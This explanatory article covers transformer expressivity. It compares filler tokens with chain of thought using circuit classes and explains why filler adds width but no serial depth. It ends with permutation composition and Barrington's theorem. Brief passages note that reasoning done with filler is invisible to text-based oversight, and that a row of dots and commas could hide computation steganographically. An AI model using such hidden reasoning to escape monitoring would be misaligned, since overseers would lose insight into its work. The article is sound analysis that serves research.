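# Filler Tokens and Chain of Thought on Problems That Need Serial Steps

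## Filler tokens, chains of thought and the circuit classes used to compare them

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. A chain of thought is a series of tokens that the model generates between a question and its answer, spelling out steps towards the answer. Filler tokens occupy the same position, but they are fixed in advance and have nothing to do with the problem, such as a row of dots. Theory papers also call them padding tokens or blank tokens.

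Filler tokens and chains of thought both give a model more computation before it answers, but they add different kinds of computation and help with different problems. The terms for describing this difference precisely come from circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies, among other things, how far a computation can run in parallel.

### From question to answer

Take a small question: "Start with 3, add 5, double the result, then subtract 4. What do you get?" The answer is 12.

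A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, splits the question into tokens and replaces the token at each position with a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, usually dozens in a large model. The designers choose the number of layers, and it stays the same whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand.

At every position, each layer first applies attention. It compares the vector at that position with the vectors at other positions, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes a weighted average of information from those positions. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. The layer adds what it has computed to the vector that was there before and passes the sum on. In a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, attention reaches only the current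 position and earlier ones, so the vector at "double" can take in information from "add 5" but not from "subtract 4".

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one as the next token. The whole computation, from input tokens to next token, is a forward pass. To produce more text, the software appends the chosen token to the input and runs another forward pass. Such models are called autoregressive because they take their own output as input, according to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey of the theory by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023).

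Width and serial depth describe how much work a forward pass can do. Width is the amount of computation that can happen in parallel. Within a layer, the hardware can update all positions at the same time because each update needs only vectors from the layer below, so width grows with the number of positions. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Layers must run in order, so the number of layers sets the serial depth of a single forward pass, and a longer question does not increase it.

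### Three ways of answering

Experimenters compare three conditions. For the question above, the text that follows the question would look like this:

| Condition | Text after the question |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | `Answer: 12` |
| Filler tokens | `. . . . . . . . . . . . Answer: 12` |
| Chain of thought | `3 + 5 = 8. 8 × 2 = 16. 16 − 4 = 12. Answer: 12` |

With an immediate answer, whatever adding, doubling and subtracting the model does has to happen inside the forward pass that yields "12".

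The dots in the second row carry no information, but each one has its own vector, and every layer computes something at that position. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that these hidden vectors can store intermediate results that later tokens use. In their account, "Lorem ipsum" or a repetition of the question would work as well as dots, provided the string takes little computation to produce.

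In the chain of thought, the model computes the "8" and writes it down. The 8 then becomes input, so the pass that doubles it doesn't have to compute 3 + 5 again. An intermediate result that a model carries forward and updates in this way is a serial state. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes filler as a chain of thought whose tokens can only be blanks. This restriction makes filler faster because the blanks are known in advance, so the model can process them all at once, whereas it must generate a chain of thought token by token.

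Chains of thought raise accuracy on most benchmarks, and there are two quite different explanations. The steps might help because of their content, with each result feeding the next. Or they might help merely because more tokens mean more computation, in which case the words are to some degree unnecessary. Replacing the steps with filler tokens, such as dots, separates the two explanations because it keeps the extra positions and removes the content.

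Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a commercial model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They replaced the chain of thought with copies of one token, a space followed by three periods. The number of copies went from zero up to the length of the longest chain of thought among 100 samples for the same question, in steps of five. A rise in accuracy would have meant that the model was doing useful computation that it never wrote down. The filler uplift is the gain in accuracy over answering immediately. Pfau and colleagues report that, as of 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks.

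Newer models do show an uplift from filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) credits Ryan Greenblatt with overturning the earlier result, using Gemini and Claude models that had no special training for filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3-235B did better with filler than when it answered immediately, but worse than with its own chain of thought. The size of that gap matters for oversight as well as for theory, because the usual alignment methods rely on judging the text a model outputs, and filler tokens don't show the model's reasoning.

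A model that gains nothing from filler tokens may never have learned to use them, because training text rarely contains long runs of dots followed by a hard answer. Pfau and colleagues found that even a small model trained to use filler needed a very particular kind of training data to learn how. A null result therefore doesn't show that the model is incapable of using the dots. Determining what no amount of training could achieve requires a mathematical account of what a forward pass can compute.

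### Circuits

Suppose eight numbers need adding up. One person keeping a running total makes seven additions, one after another. Four people can instead add the numbers in pairs, then two of them can add the four results in pairs, and one can add the last two. This still takes seven additions (4 + 2 + 1), but only three rounds, so the serial depth drops from seven to three. Whether a problem needs many serial steps depends on the best possible way of organising the work, which may take fewer serial steps than the way people usually write out the solution.

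Boolean circuits make this precise. A circuit takes bits as input and passes them through a network of gates with no loops. Each gate computes a simple function of the bits it receives, such as AND, OR or NOT, and one gate produces the output. The circuit's size is the number of gates (some authors count the inputs too), which measures the total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures the time the computation takes if every gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready. Its fan-in is the maximum number of inputs a gate may have. An AND gate with a thousand inputs does in one step what takes ten layers of two-input AND gates, so a statement about depth means little unless the fan-in is also given.

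A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem in general takes a circuit family, with a separate circuit for each input length n. We compare families by how their size and depth grow with n. A family has polynomial size if the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵.

If the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated, someone could build the right answers into them by hand. Strobl and colleagues note that such families can even "solve" some problems that no computer program can. Theorists rule this out with a uniformity condition, which requires that a simple procedure be able to construct the circuit for any given n. The classes below assume this condition.

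### AC0, TC0, NC1 and P

AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with NOT gates and AND and OR gates of any fan-in. Constant depth means that the number of layers does not grow with the length of the input. Adding two binary numbers is in AC0, even though the method taught in school carries from one column to the next. A carry arrives in a given column exactly when some column further right contains two 1s and every column in between contains at least one 1. A circuit can check that condition for all pairs of columns at the same time, with one AND gate per pair, and then combine the results with OR gates, so a handful of layers is enough for numbers of any length.

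TC0 is AC0 with majority gates added. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1 (some definitions use "at least half", which gives the same class). These gates let a circuit count, which is enough to compute parity, i.e. whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. With some extra constant inputs, a majority gate can test whether a string has at least k 1s, for any k. One layer of such gates tests every k from 1 to n, the length of the string. The number of 1s is odd exactly when, for some odd k, the test for k succeeds and the test for k + 1 fails. Sorting, integer multiplication and integer division are also in TC0.

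TC0 is the class that matters most for transformers. Attention takes weighted averages over all positions. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that threshold circuits, whose gates check whether at least a set number of their inputs are 1, can do the required sums and divisions in constant depth. A fixed transformer without a chain of thought can therefore solve only problems in TC0, even with a polynomial number of filler tokens.

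NC1 allows more depth but only two-input gates. It contains the problems that such circuits can solve with polynomial size and a depth proportional to the logarithm of n. With two-input gates, an output at depth d can depend on at most 2ᵈ inputs, so an answer that depends on a million bits needs at least 20 layers. Logarithmic depth is therefore within a constant factor of the minimum for an answer that depends on all n input bits. *Topology inside NC¹* (Allender, Pochuev and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition of NC1 as the functions that Boolean formulas of polynomial size can express. The standard example is working out whether a formula like "(true AND false) OR (NOT false)" is true, when the formula may be very long and deeply nested. Permutation composition, which means finding the net effect of a list of rearrangements, is also in NC1.

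Finally, P contains every problem that an ordinary computer, working one step at a time, can solve in a polynomial number of steps. Lance Fortnow gives the determinant of a matrix as an example in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant in polynomial time by clearing one column after another, with each round working on the matrix left by the previous one. The determinant doesn't require this many serial rounds, because another method computes it with only additions and multiplications, and theorists know how to rearrange any such computation so that its depth grows only as the square of log n.

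### Reductions and complete problems

With present methods, theorists usually can't prove outright that a problem needs depth, but they can use reductions to compare problems with each other.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a recipe that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. For instance, to find out whether most bits in a string are 1s, one can sort them with the 1s first and check the bit just past the middle. Sorting is therefore at least as hard as computing a majority. The recipe must be easy to carry out, because one that could solve A on its own could simply output a trivial instance of B with the same answer, which would make the comparison worthless. For the classes here, the usual requirement is that an AC0 circuit can carry out the recipe.

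A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Formula evaluation and permutation composition with five objects are both NC1-complete. The textbook example of a P-complete problem is circuit evaluation, where the task is to find the output of a circuit of any depth, given the circuit and its input bits.

If one NC1-complete problem had TC0 circuits, every problem in NC1 would have them too. An AC0 circuit could translate any NC1 problem into the complete one, and the TC0 circuit could then solve it. Both circuits have constant depth, so the combined circuit does too. Therefore, if any problem in NC1 is outside TC0, every NC1-complete problem is also outside TC0.

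### What is proved, and what it means for a real model

The four classes form a chain, AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ P. The first inclusion holds by definition. The second holds because a small, logarithmic-depth circuit of two-input gates can replace each many-input gate, and a constant number of such layers still has logarithmic depth. The third holds because an ordinary computer can construct a polynomial-size circuit and evaluate it gate by gate.

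Only the first inclusion, of AC0 in TC0, is known to be strict. Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved in the early 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, which TC0 circuits can. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) lists every inclusion from TC0 up to P as possibly an equality. Nearly everyone in the field believes that TC0 and NC1 differ, but Altabaa and colleagues still had to treat this as a conjecture in October 2026.

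Proving that TC0 and NC1 differ requires showing that some problem in NC1 needs more than polynomially many gates in threshold circuits of every constant depth, and known results are far from this. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) builds on a 2016 theorem of Kane and Williams that some problem in P needs roughly n¹·⁵ gates, a small polynomial, in threshold circuits with only two layers. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes proving a lower bound beyond all polynomials for threshold circuits of arbitrary constant depth as a central open problem.

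Any claim that filler tokens cannot solve an NC1-complete problem assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different, which has not been proved. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, which means that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. This does not settle whether TC0 and NC1 are different. Fortnow explains that such algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, and that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes.

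A second qualification, which matters more in practice, is that all of these classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Strobl and colleagues point out that many of the distinctions between classes disappear once a maximum length is fixed. For example, there are only about two million inputs of up to 20 bits, and a constant-depth circuit can simply list the ones where the answer is yes. If a problem lies outside TC0, no single transformer answers it correctly at every length without a chain of thought, but a model may still succeed at length 5 or 50, and the theorem can't be used to predict the length at which it starts to fail. The question about 3, 5, 2 and 4 has three steps, and a model with dozens of layers has enough depth for that, so circuit complexity would not explain a wrong answer.

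A problem's membership in TC0 does not guarantee that a transformer will solve it in practice. Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories of transformers with the behavior of small trained models and large pretrained ones. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. For example, parity is in TC0, but the small transformers in their experiments could not fit even the examples they were trained on. The researchers attributed this failure to a problem with training rather than a limit on what the architecture can express.

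## Why filler tokens add width but no serial depth

A filler token gives every layer of a transformer one more vector to compute, but the data still passes through the same number of layers between the question and the answer.

### Paths through the grid

The vectors of a forward pass can be arranged in a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. Tokens enter at the bottom, and the model predicts the next token from the top of the last column. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) defines a layer as a function of the previous layer's vectors. In a decoder, information can therefore move only straight up or up and to the right, exactly one row per move.

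A transformer with 4 layers that answers a 6-token question immediately computes 6 × 4 = 24 vectors, and every path from a question token to the answer passes through 4 layers. Adding 100 dots after the question widens the grid to 106 columns, so the model computes 424 vectors. The number of paths from the last question token to the answer rises from one, straight up the column, to 176,851. Each path still has 4 steps, because every step goes up one layer. With 10,000 dots there are about 167 billion paths, all of length 4.

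Each dot can pass a result to a later dot, but each transfer uses up a layer. In a four-layer model, if the first dot has a result in layer 1, the second can use it in layer 2, the third in layer 3 and the fourth in layer 4, but no layers remain to continue the chain to the hundredth dot. The model can't use what it computes at a dot in the top layer, because there is no higher layer to read it. The forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* makes the same argument, comparing filler to enlarging a model's layers and a chain of thought to adding layers.

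Suppose this model needs two layers for each arithmetic operation. If it worked through the earlier question in order (start with 3, add 5, double the result, subtract 4), it would have 8 after the second layer and 16 after the fourth, with no layers left for the subtraction. It could repeat the calculation at all 100 dots, but it would only get as far as 16 each time.

### Back to the bottom

If a chain of thought of 100 tokens replaces the dots, there are still 106 columns and 4 rows, so the model still computes 424 vectors. But the first token of the chain comes from the top of column 6, after 4 layers, and the software places it at the bottom of column 7. It then influences all 4 layers again before the model picks the next token, which enters at the bottom of column 8. The answer comes from the top of column 106. The longest path therefore climbs 101 columns, from column 6 to column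 106, and takes 404 layer-steps.

| Condition | Vectors computed | Successive forward passes | Longest path, in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 24 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 filler tokens | 424 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 chain-of-thought tokens | 424 | 101 | 404 |

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a transformer can get information from later layers back to earlier ones only by generating tokens. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to 0. In the arithmetic example, once the model has written "8", the next pass has four more layers to double it and subtract 4.

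Going back to the bottom layer also means that the model doesn't need its facts stored in the right order. A comment under the forum post on sequential reasoning gives the example of asking when Obama's wife was born. Within a single pass, the layers that work out who his wife is have to come before the layers that retrieve her date of birth. If the model first writes "Michelle Obama", the next pass starts from the bottom layer, so either fact can be in any layer.

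### Zero bits

A dot also enters at the bottom of the next column, but it is the same dot whatever the model has just computed. A choice among N options can carry at most log₂ N bits, so a token generated from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry almost 17 bits, and a choice between two symbols can carry one. A fixed token is a choice among one option, so it carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits from the top of one column to the bottom of the next.

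The filler tokens don't have to be identical for this to hold. The words in a passage of "Lorem ipsum" vary, but the experimenter chose them without knowing what the model would compute, so they carry no information about its results. Each filler token does have its own position in the sequence, and the model can use that position to do different work at different filler tokens. The small models trained by Pfau and colleagues divided up their task this way.

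A model gains no serial depth by generating the dots itself. If it has learned to output exactly 100 dots before every answer, the software may well run 101 passes, which takes longer, but those passes produce the same vectors as if the dots had been supplied from the start.

Because the tokens are fixed, software can process all the filler in one parallel pass. This makes filler fast, but it also limits serial depth. If four rounds of parallel work can fill in the whole grid, the grid can't contain a chain of five dependent rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff and suggest that any architecture as parallelizable as the transformer will have similar limits.

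Li and colleagues use the argument that filler tokens add no serial depth to explain an early experiment by Wei and colleagues. In that experiment, a model prompted to output only dots, one for each token the solution would have needed, did no better than when it answered directly. The result fits the theory, but the model's lack of training with dots could also explain it.

### Layers are not the same as steps

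The limit applies to layers, and a problem with three written steps doesn't necessarily need three rounds of computation. In the arithmetic example, the model could double the 3 and the 5 at the same time, then compute 6 + 10 − 4 as a single sum to get the correct answer, 12. Those two rounds fit into four layers.

Filler can make room for such rearrangements. One commenter on the forum post notes that a step which takes too many layers at a single position may take fewer if the model can spread it over many positions. The post itself describes another trick, computing the next step for every possible result of the current one in parallel, then keeping only the branch that applies. So filler may well raise accuracy on tasks that look serial to a person, but it can't help when every way of organising the work needs more rounds than the model has layers.

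A reply to that comment, *Filler tokens don't allow for serially deeper cognition than what architectural limits*, disputes that depth stays constant. Attention sums numbers from every position, and if each addition takes two numbers, summing T numbers takes log₂ T rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count depth this way, so by their measure a longer input makes each attention layer slightly deeper.

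This is correct, but the effect is small. In the example, going from 6 to 106 positions lengthens each sum from 3 rounds to 7, and 10,000 dots lengthen it to 14. Doubling the number of dots adds about one round to each sum, whereas doubling a chain of thought roughly doubles the whole path. The extra rounds are also of little use for reasoning, because they only finish adding up a list. They don't add to the depth of a threshold circuit, which can add a whole list of numbers in constant depth.

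### A circuit for the whole pass

The number of layers in a transformer doesn't determine how much each layer can compute. If one layer could run an arbitrary program, four would be enough. Merrill and Sabharwal rule this out. For any transformer with a fixed number of layers, they construct a threshold circuit that computes the same function and whose depth doesn't depend on the length of the input.

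They assume that each vector fits into c·log n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. Most operations in a layer involve only one or two vectors, so a circuit can carry them out with a lookup table. A string of c·log n bits has only n^c possible values. The circuit has one AND gate to detect each value and one OR gate for each output bit, which fires if that bit should be 1 for the detected value. With a row of NOT gates at the start, the circuit has depth 3 and polynomial size.

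The exception is the sum in attention, which involves all n positions at once. Adding n such numbers is in TC0, so a threshold circuit can do it in some constant depth, which they write as d⊕. One layer of the transformer then becomes five stages of circuit:

1. Compute how strongly each position should attend to each other position (depth 3).
2. Add up these scores for each position (depth d⊕).
3. Divide each score by its total and multiply the result by the corresponding vector (depth 3).
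4. Add up the weighted vectors (depth d⊕).
5. Apply the feed-forward network and the rest of the layer (depth 3).

Each layer therefore has depth 9 + 2d⊕. Turning the tokens into vectors at the start adds 3, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d. For the model with 4 layers, that is 39 + 8d⊕. The depth does not depend on the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a simple procedure can build the circuit for each n, so the result satisfies the uniformity condition.

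Filler tokens change only the length of the input. If n² dots follow a question of n tokens, the same construction, applied to n + n² positions, gives a circuit of the same depth with more gates. For example, if the number of gates grew as the cube of the number of positions, it would now grow as n⁶ instead of n³. The number of gates stays polynomial for any polynomial number of dots, because a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial. Pfau and colleagues use this fact to conclude that transformers with filler remain in TC0. The precision assumption also still holds, since the logarithm of n² is twice the logarithm of n.

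The construction does not work for a chain of thought. The circuit can contain the dots as constants because they are the same for every question of a given length, but generated tokens depend on what the model has computed. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their setup does not cover decoders that condition on their own earlier output.

TC0 is therefore an upper bound on what transformers can solve with filler tokens. The bound is tight because padded transformers can solve every problem in TC0, as Merrill and Sabharwal proved in their later paper on padding and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) restates.

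Whether that ceiling excludes problems in NC1 depends on an unproved conjecture, but one result about depth needs no conjecture. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that polynomially many filler tokens cannot fully make up for missing layers in transformers whose numbers have a constant number of bits. For any number of layers, some larger number makes more problems solvable, even when both models may use any polynomial number of filler tokens. The proof relies on Håstad's theorem that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute some functions at one depth that no polynomial-size circuit can compute at the depth below.

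### If an assumption fails

The bound holds only if the number of layers stays fixed. The circuit's depth is proportional to d, so a model that uses more layers for longer questions can exceed the bound. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that a transformer which runs the same layers m times, with m dummy tokens after the question, can reproduce m steps of another model's chain of thought. The depth comes from repeating the layers, while the dummy tokens supply the positions.

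The argument also requires the number of filler tokens to stay polynomial. With exponentially many, a model could in principle look up the answer to any question. A question of n bits has 2ⁿ possible versions, so the model would need 2ⁿ dots, one for each version. Each dot would compare the actual question with its assigned version, and the last position would fetch the answer from the dot that matched. This is impractical, because a 100-bit question would already need about 10³⁰ dots. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also restrict the size of their circuits, because a big enough lookup table can compute any function.

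The TC0 bound depends on the transformer's numerical precision. The lookup tables in the proof have 2ᵖ entries for p bits, so they become exponentially large if p grows in proportion to n. London and Kanade report that Chiang has nevertheless extended the bound to polynomially many bits. The bound fails with infinite precision, which early proofs relied on to show that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can compute anything a computer can. Li and colleagues prove that with a constant number of bits, a transformer of constant depth without a chain of thought can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class than TC0.

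At input lengths like GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, a precision bound that grows with log n is a reasonable description of real models, even though their fixed number of bits might seem to put them in AC0. At that length, log₂ n is only 11, and Merrill and Sabharwal consider numbers of 16 or 32 bits.

One gap remains between the proofs and the hardware. Computers use floating-point numbers and round after each addition instead of once at the end. Adding n numbers one at a time is therefore a chain of n dependent operations, and it isn't obvious that a constant-depth circuit can reproduce the result. Li and colleagues show that it can when the precision is constant, and also when it is logarithmic and the numbers are fixed-point. They leave open the case of logarithmic precision with floating-point numbers. A model seems unlikely to exploit this gap in practice, because it would have to do its serial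 reasoning in the rounding errors of its attention sums.

### Which design choices matter

A theorem about an idealised transformer might depend on some detail of the idealisation. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, checked which details matter for transformers with polynomially many filler tokens. They varied the type of attention, the length of the vectors, the precision, the number of layers, and whether one set of weights has to serve inputs of every length. Only precision and the number of layers had a major effect on which problems the model can solve.

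Precision matters because it limits how accurately a model can count. Suppose attention averages over 10,000 positions and the model has to determine whether more than half of them contain a 1. The average is 0.5001 with 5,001 ones and 0.5 with 5,000, so a model that keeps only three decimal places can't tell these apart. If precision stays constant, every model has this problem once inputs are long enough, so it can't reproduce a majority gate over all positions, and its upper bound is AC0. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, the upper bound rises to TC0, where it remains even with polynomially many bits.

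Longer vectors can't replace precision, because the added numbers are just as coarse. Vectors do need to be long enough for the model to tell its positions apart, which takes log₂ N bits for N positions. A 6-token question followed by 10,000 dots requires 14 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, so large models easily meet this condition.

Theorists often study a simplified form of attention in which each position averages over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Svete and colleagues prove that softmax attention can imitate the simplified form exactly, given logarithmic precision and suitably scaled scores. If the model may use different parameters for each input length, and a simple program can construct them, only the uniformity condition on the matching circuits changes.

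This robustness is specific to padded transformers. Without filler, small changes such as the type of attention can greatly change what a transformer can compute. So the ceiling for filler probably describes real models better than most results in this area, although Svete and colleagues caution that their upper bounds may not carry over to floating-point arithmetic. They also make no claims about what models can learn. In practice, longer vectors or a different attention function won't let a model use dots for serial work, but more layers will let it do more serial work, with or without dots.

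### Dots that the model chooses

The argument so far depends on the tokens being fixed. If the model instead chose each token itself, either a dot or a comma, each token could carry one bit from the top layer back to the bottom. One bit per token is enough for serial computation. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit of T gates by generating about T tokens, each of which records the output of one gate as a 0 or a 1. The model could write a dot for 0 and a comma for 1, and a reader would see only a meaningless row of punctuation.

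Such a row of punctuation would be a chain of thought in the sense used here, even though nobody could read it. The forum post mentions this possibility as steganography, which means hiding a message in innocent-looking text. Whether a token is filler depends on how it got there, not how it looks, so a fluent paragraph of reasoning is filler if the experimenter inserts the same paragraph after every question.

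A model that makes only a few free choices stays within TC0. Ten choices between a dot and a comma allow only 1,024 different rows, and a circuit can try all of them in parallel. For each row, it checks whether the model would have produced every mark, given the question and the marks before it. If the model always picks its most likely token, exactly one row passes, and the circuit outputs that row's answer. With 100 choices there are about 10³⁰ rows, too many to try. Li and colleagues show that this method works as long as the number of chosen tokens grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, because the number of rows then stays polynomial.

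The same method covers a model that can write only dots but controls when to stop. With a limit of 10,000 dots, there are 10,001 possible rows, so the length can carry about 13 bits. The vectors at the dots are the same as if an experimenter had supplied them, and the model controls only which column it answers from. A circuit can work out in parallel what the model would do at each column, find the first one where it stops, and read off the answer there, all in constant depth.

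## Permutation composition and the limit on filler tokens

A fixed transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens stays inside TC0, so it can't solve a problem outside that class. The standard candidate for such a problem is permutation composition.

### Five cups and a list of shuffles

Cups A, B, C, D and E stand in positions 1 to 5. Someone reads out three shuffles: swap the cups in positions 1 and 2, move every cup one place to the right (the last one moves to position 1), and swap the cups in positions 3 and 5. The row changes from ABCDE to BACDE, then to EBACD, then to EBDCA, so cup A ends in position 5. The same three shuffles in reverse order give ACBED, with cup A in position 1.

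Adding a list of digits modulo 10 means keeping only the last digit of the total. The digits 7, 4, 9 and 4 add up to 24, so the answer is 4 in any order. Because the answer depends only on how often each digit occurs, a threshold circuit can count all ten digits at the same time and work out the answer from the counts, so this problem is in TC0. Counting doesn't work for the cups, because two lists with the same shuffles in a different order can leave the cups in different places.

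The grouping doesn't matter when composing shuffles, so the third and fourth can be merged into one before knowing what the first two did. Five cups have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible arrangements, so merging two shuffles takes one lookup in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses this property to compose a list with a balanced tree, which merges neighboring pairs in each round until one shuffle remains. A thousand shuffles take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length, which puts the problem in NC1. Putting it in TC0 would require a method whose number of rounds stays constant as the list gets longer.

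Theorists usually study a yes-or-no version, the word problem for S5, which asks whether a list of shuffles returns every cup to its starting position. S5 is the set of all 120 shuffles of five objects. This version is hardly easier than finding the net shuffle, because a circuit that solves it can also be used to find the net shuffle. One can make 120 copies of the list, add the reverse of a different shuffle to the end of each, and run the circuit on all of them in parallel. The net shuffle is the one whose reverse was added to the copy that gets a "yes".

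### Why five cups are harder than four

The shuffles of five cups form a group, which means that doing two shuffles in a row gives another shuffle, and every shuffle can be undone by another. The digits 0 to 9 also form a group under addition modulo 10. The group that the items in the list come from determines whether constant depth is enough.

Counting can still work when the order of the shuffles matters, as it does with three cups. If the positions are numbered 0, 1 and 2 around a circle, every shuffle either rotates the circle, moving the cup at position p to p + k, or flips it, moving the cup at p to −p + k, with all arithmetic modulo 3. Each later flip in the list reverses the sign of k. So a circuit can count the flips after every item in parallel, and give each k a plus sign if the count is even and a minus sign if it is odd. It then adds up the signed numbers. These two rounds of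 counting are enough for a list of any length. For the list "rotate by 1, flip with k = 0, rotate by 1", the sum is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, and the cup that started at 0 does end at 0.

The general test uses commutators. The commutator of two shuffles x and y is the result of doing x, doing y, undoing x and then undoing y. If the order of x and y makes no difference, the cups end up back where they started. Otherwise some shuffle is left over. The commutators of all pairs of shuffles, together with their combinations, form a group that may be smaller than the original. The original group is solvable if repeating this process on each new group eventually leaves only the shuffle that does nothing.

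| Items in the list | Size of the group at each stage | Constant-depth method |
|---|---|---|
| Digits modulo 10 | 10 → 1 | Yes |
| Shuffles of three cups | 6 → 3 → 1 | Yes |
| Shuffles of four cups | 24 → 12 → 4 → 1 | Yes |
| Shuffles of five cups | 120 → 60 → 60 → … | None known |

In a solvable group, each stage becomes a fixed number of rounds of counting. With five cups, the process can't go past the first stage. That stage leaves A5, the 60 shuffles that consist of an even number of swaps, and the commutators of A5 generate all of A5, so there is no simpler part to count first.

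*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) extends this to transformers, proving that an idealised transformer with logarithmic precision can count modulo a prime number in 8 layers, and that stacking such blocks handles any solvable group. The 24 shuffles of four cups break down into four counts, three modulo 2 and one modulo 3, because 24 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 3. By this construction, 32 layers can compose lists of these shuffles of any length without filler. The paper also applies the distinction to code, where an update such as `x = x + 5`, on a variable with finitely many values, is of the solvable kind, while swapping the contents of variables leads to the general kind once there are five or more of them.

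### Barrington's theorem

Nobody has found a counting method for five cups, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. David Barrington gave a much better reason to doubt that one exists in 1989, when he showed how to rewrite any problem in NC1 as a list of shuffles of five cups. A constant-depth method for the cups would therefore work for everything in NC1.

In the construction, a list of shuffles stands for "false" if its net effect is to leave every cup in place, and for "true" if its net effect is a particular 5-cycle, a shuffle that moves all five cups around a single loop. For example, the 5-cycle a = (1 2 3 4 5) moves the cup in position 1 to position 2, the cup in 2 to 3, and so on, and the cup in 5 back to 1. An input bit x needs only one shuffle, which is the cycle a if x = 1 and the shuffle that moves no cups if x = 0.

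For AND, we use a second 5-cycle, b = (1 3 5 4 2), and encode the bit y as the shuffle b if y = 1 and as no shuffle if y = 0. The list for "x AND y" is the commutator, which consists of the shuffle for x, the shuffle for y, the reverse of the shuffle for x, and the reverse of the shuffle for y, in that order. If both bits are 1, the cups move as follows.

| Starting position | After a | After b | After a⁻¹ | After b⁻¹ |
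|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

When x and y are both 1, the four shuffles combine to give the 5-cycle (1 3 2 5 4). If x = 0, both of its shuffles do nothing, and b and its reverse cancel. If y = 0, a and its reverse cancel. So the four shuffles act as an AND gate, with an effect only when both bits are 1.

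The output is a different 5-cycle from a, but the next gate may need a. Relabelling the positions fixes this. Swapping positions 2 and 3 and positions 4 and 5, both before and after running the list, turns (1 3 2 5 4) into (1 2 3 4 5). If the list originally left every position unchanged, it still does. A suitable relabelling can turn any 5-cycle into any other, and it adds no length because the extra swaps merge with the first and last shuffles of the list.

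NOT only requires adding the reverse of the 5-cycle to the end of a list. The new list then does nothing for "true" and produces the reversed 5-cycle for "false". Relabelling can turn that cycle into whichever 5-cycle the next gate needs. OR can be built from AND and NOT, since "x OR y" equals "NOT (NOT x AND NOT y)".

Only AND and OR gates make the list longer. The list for each gate contains both input lists twice, once forwards and once reversed, so each layer of gates multiplies the length by at most 4. The list for "(x AND y) AND (z AND w)" has 16 shuffles, and a circuit of depth d needs at most 4ᵈ. This bound grows exponentially with depth, but circuits in NC1 have depth c·log₂ n for some constant c, where n is the input length, so they need at most n²ᶜ shuffles, which is a polynomial. With c = 1 and an input of 2²⁰ bits (about a million), the list has at most 4²⁰ shuffles, about 1.1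 trillion, which is the square of the input length.

Each shuffle on the list depends on at most one input bit, so an AC0 circuit can write out the list. The translation is therefore a valid reduction, and composing permutations of five objects is NC1-complete. A 5-cycle moves every cup, so checking where the first cup ends up gives the answer. Following one cup is therefore as hard, in this sense, as following all five. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* cites Barrington's result for every non-solvable group and applies it to a picture puzzle with shuffles from A5, in which a model has to follow five lines from one side of an image to the other.

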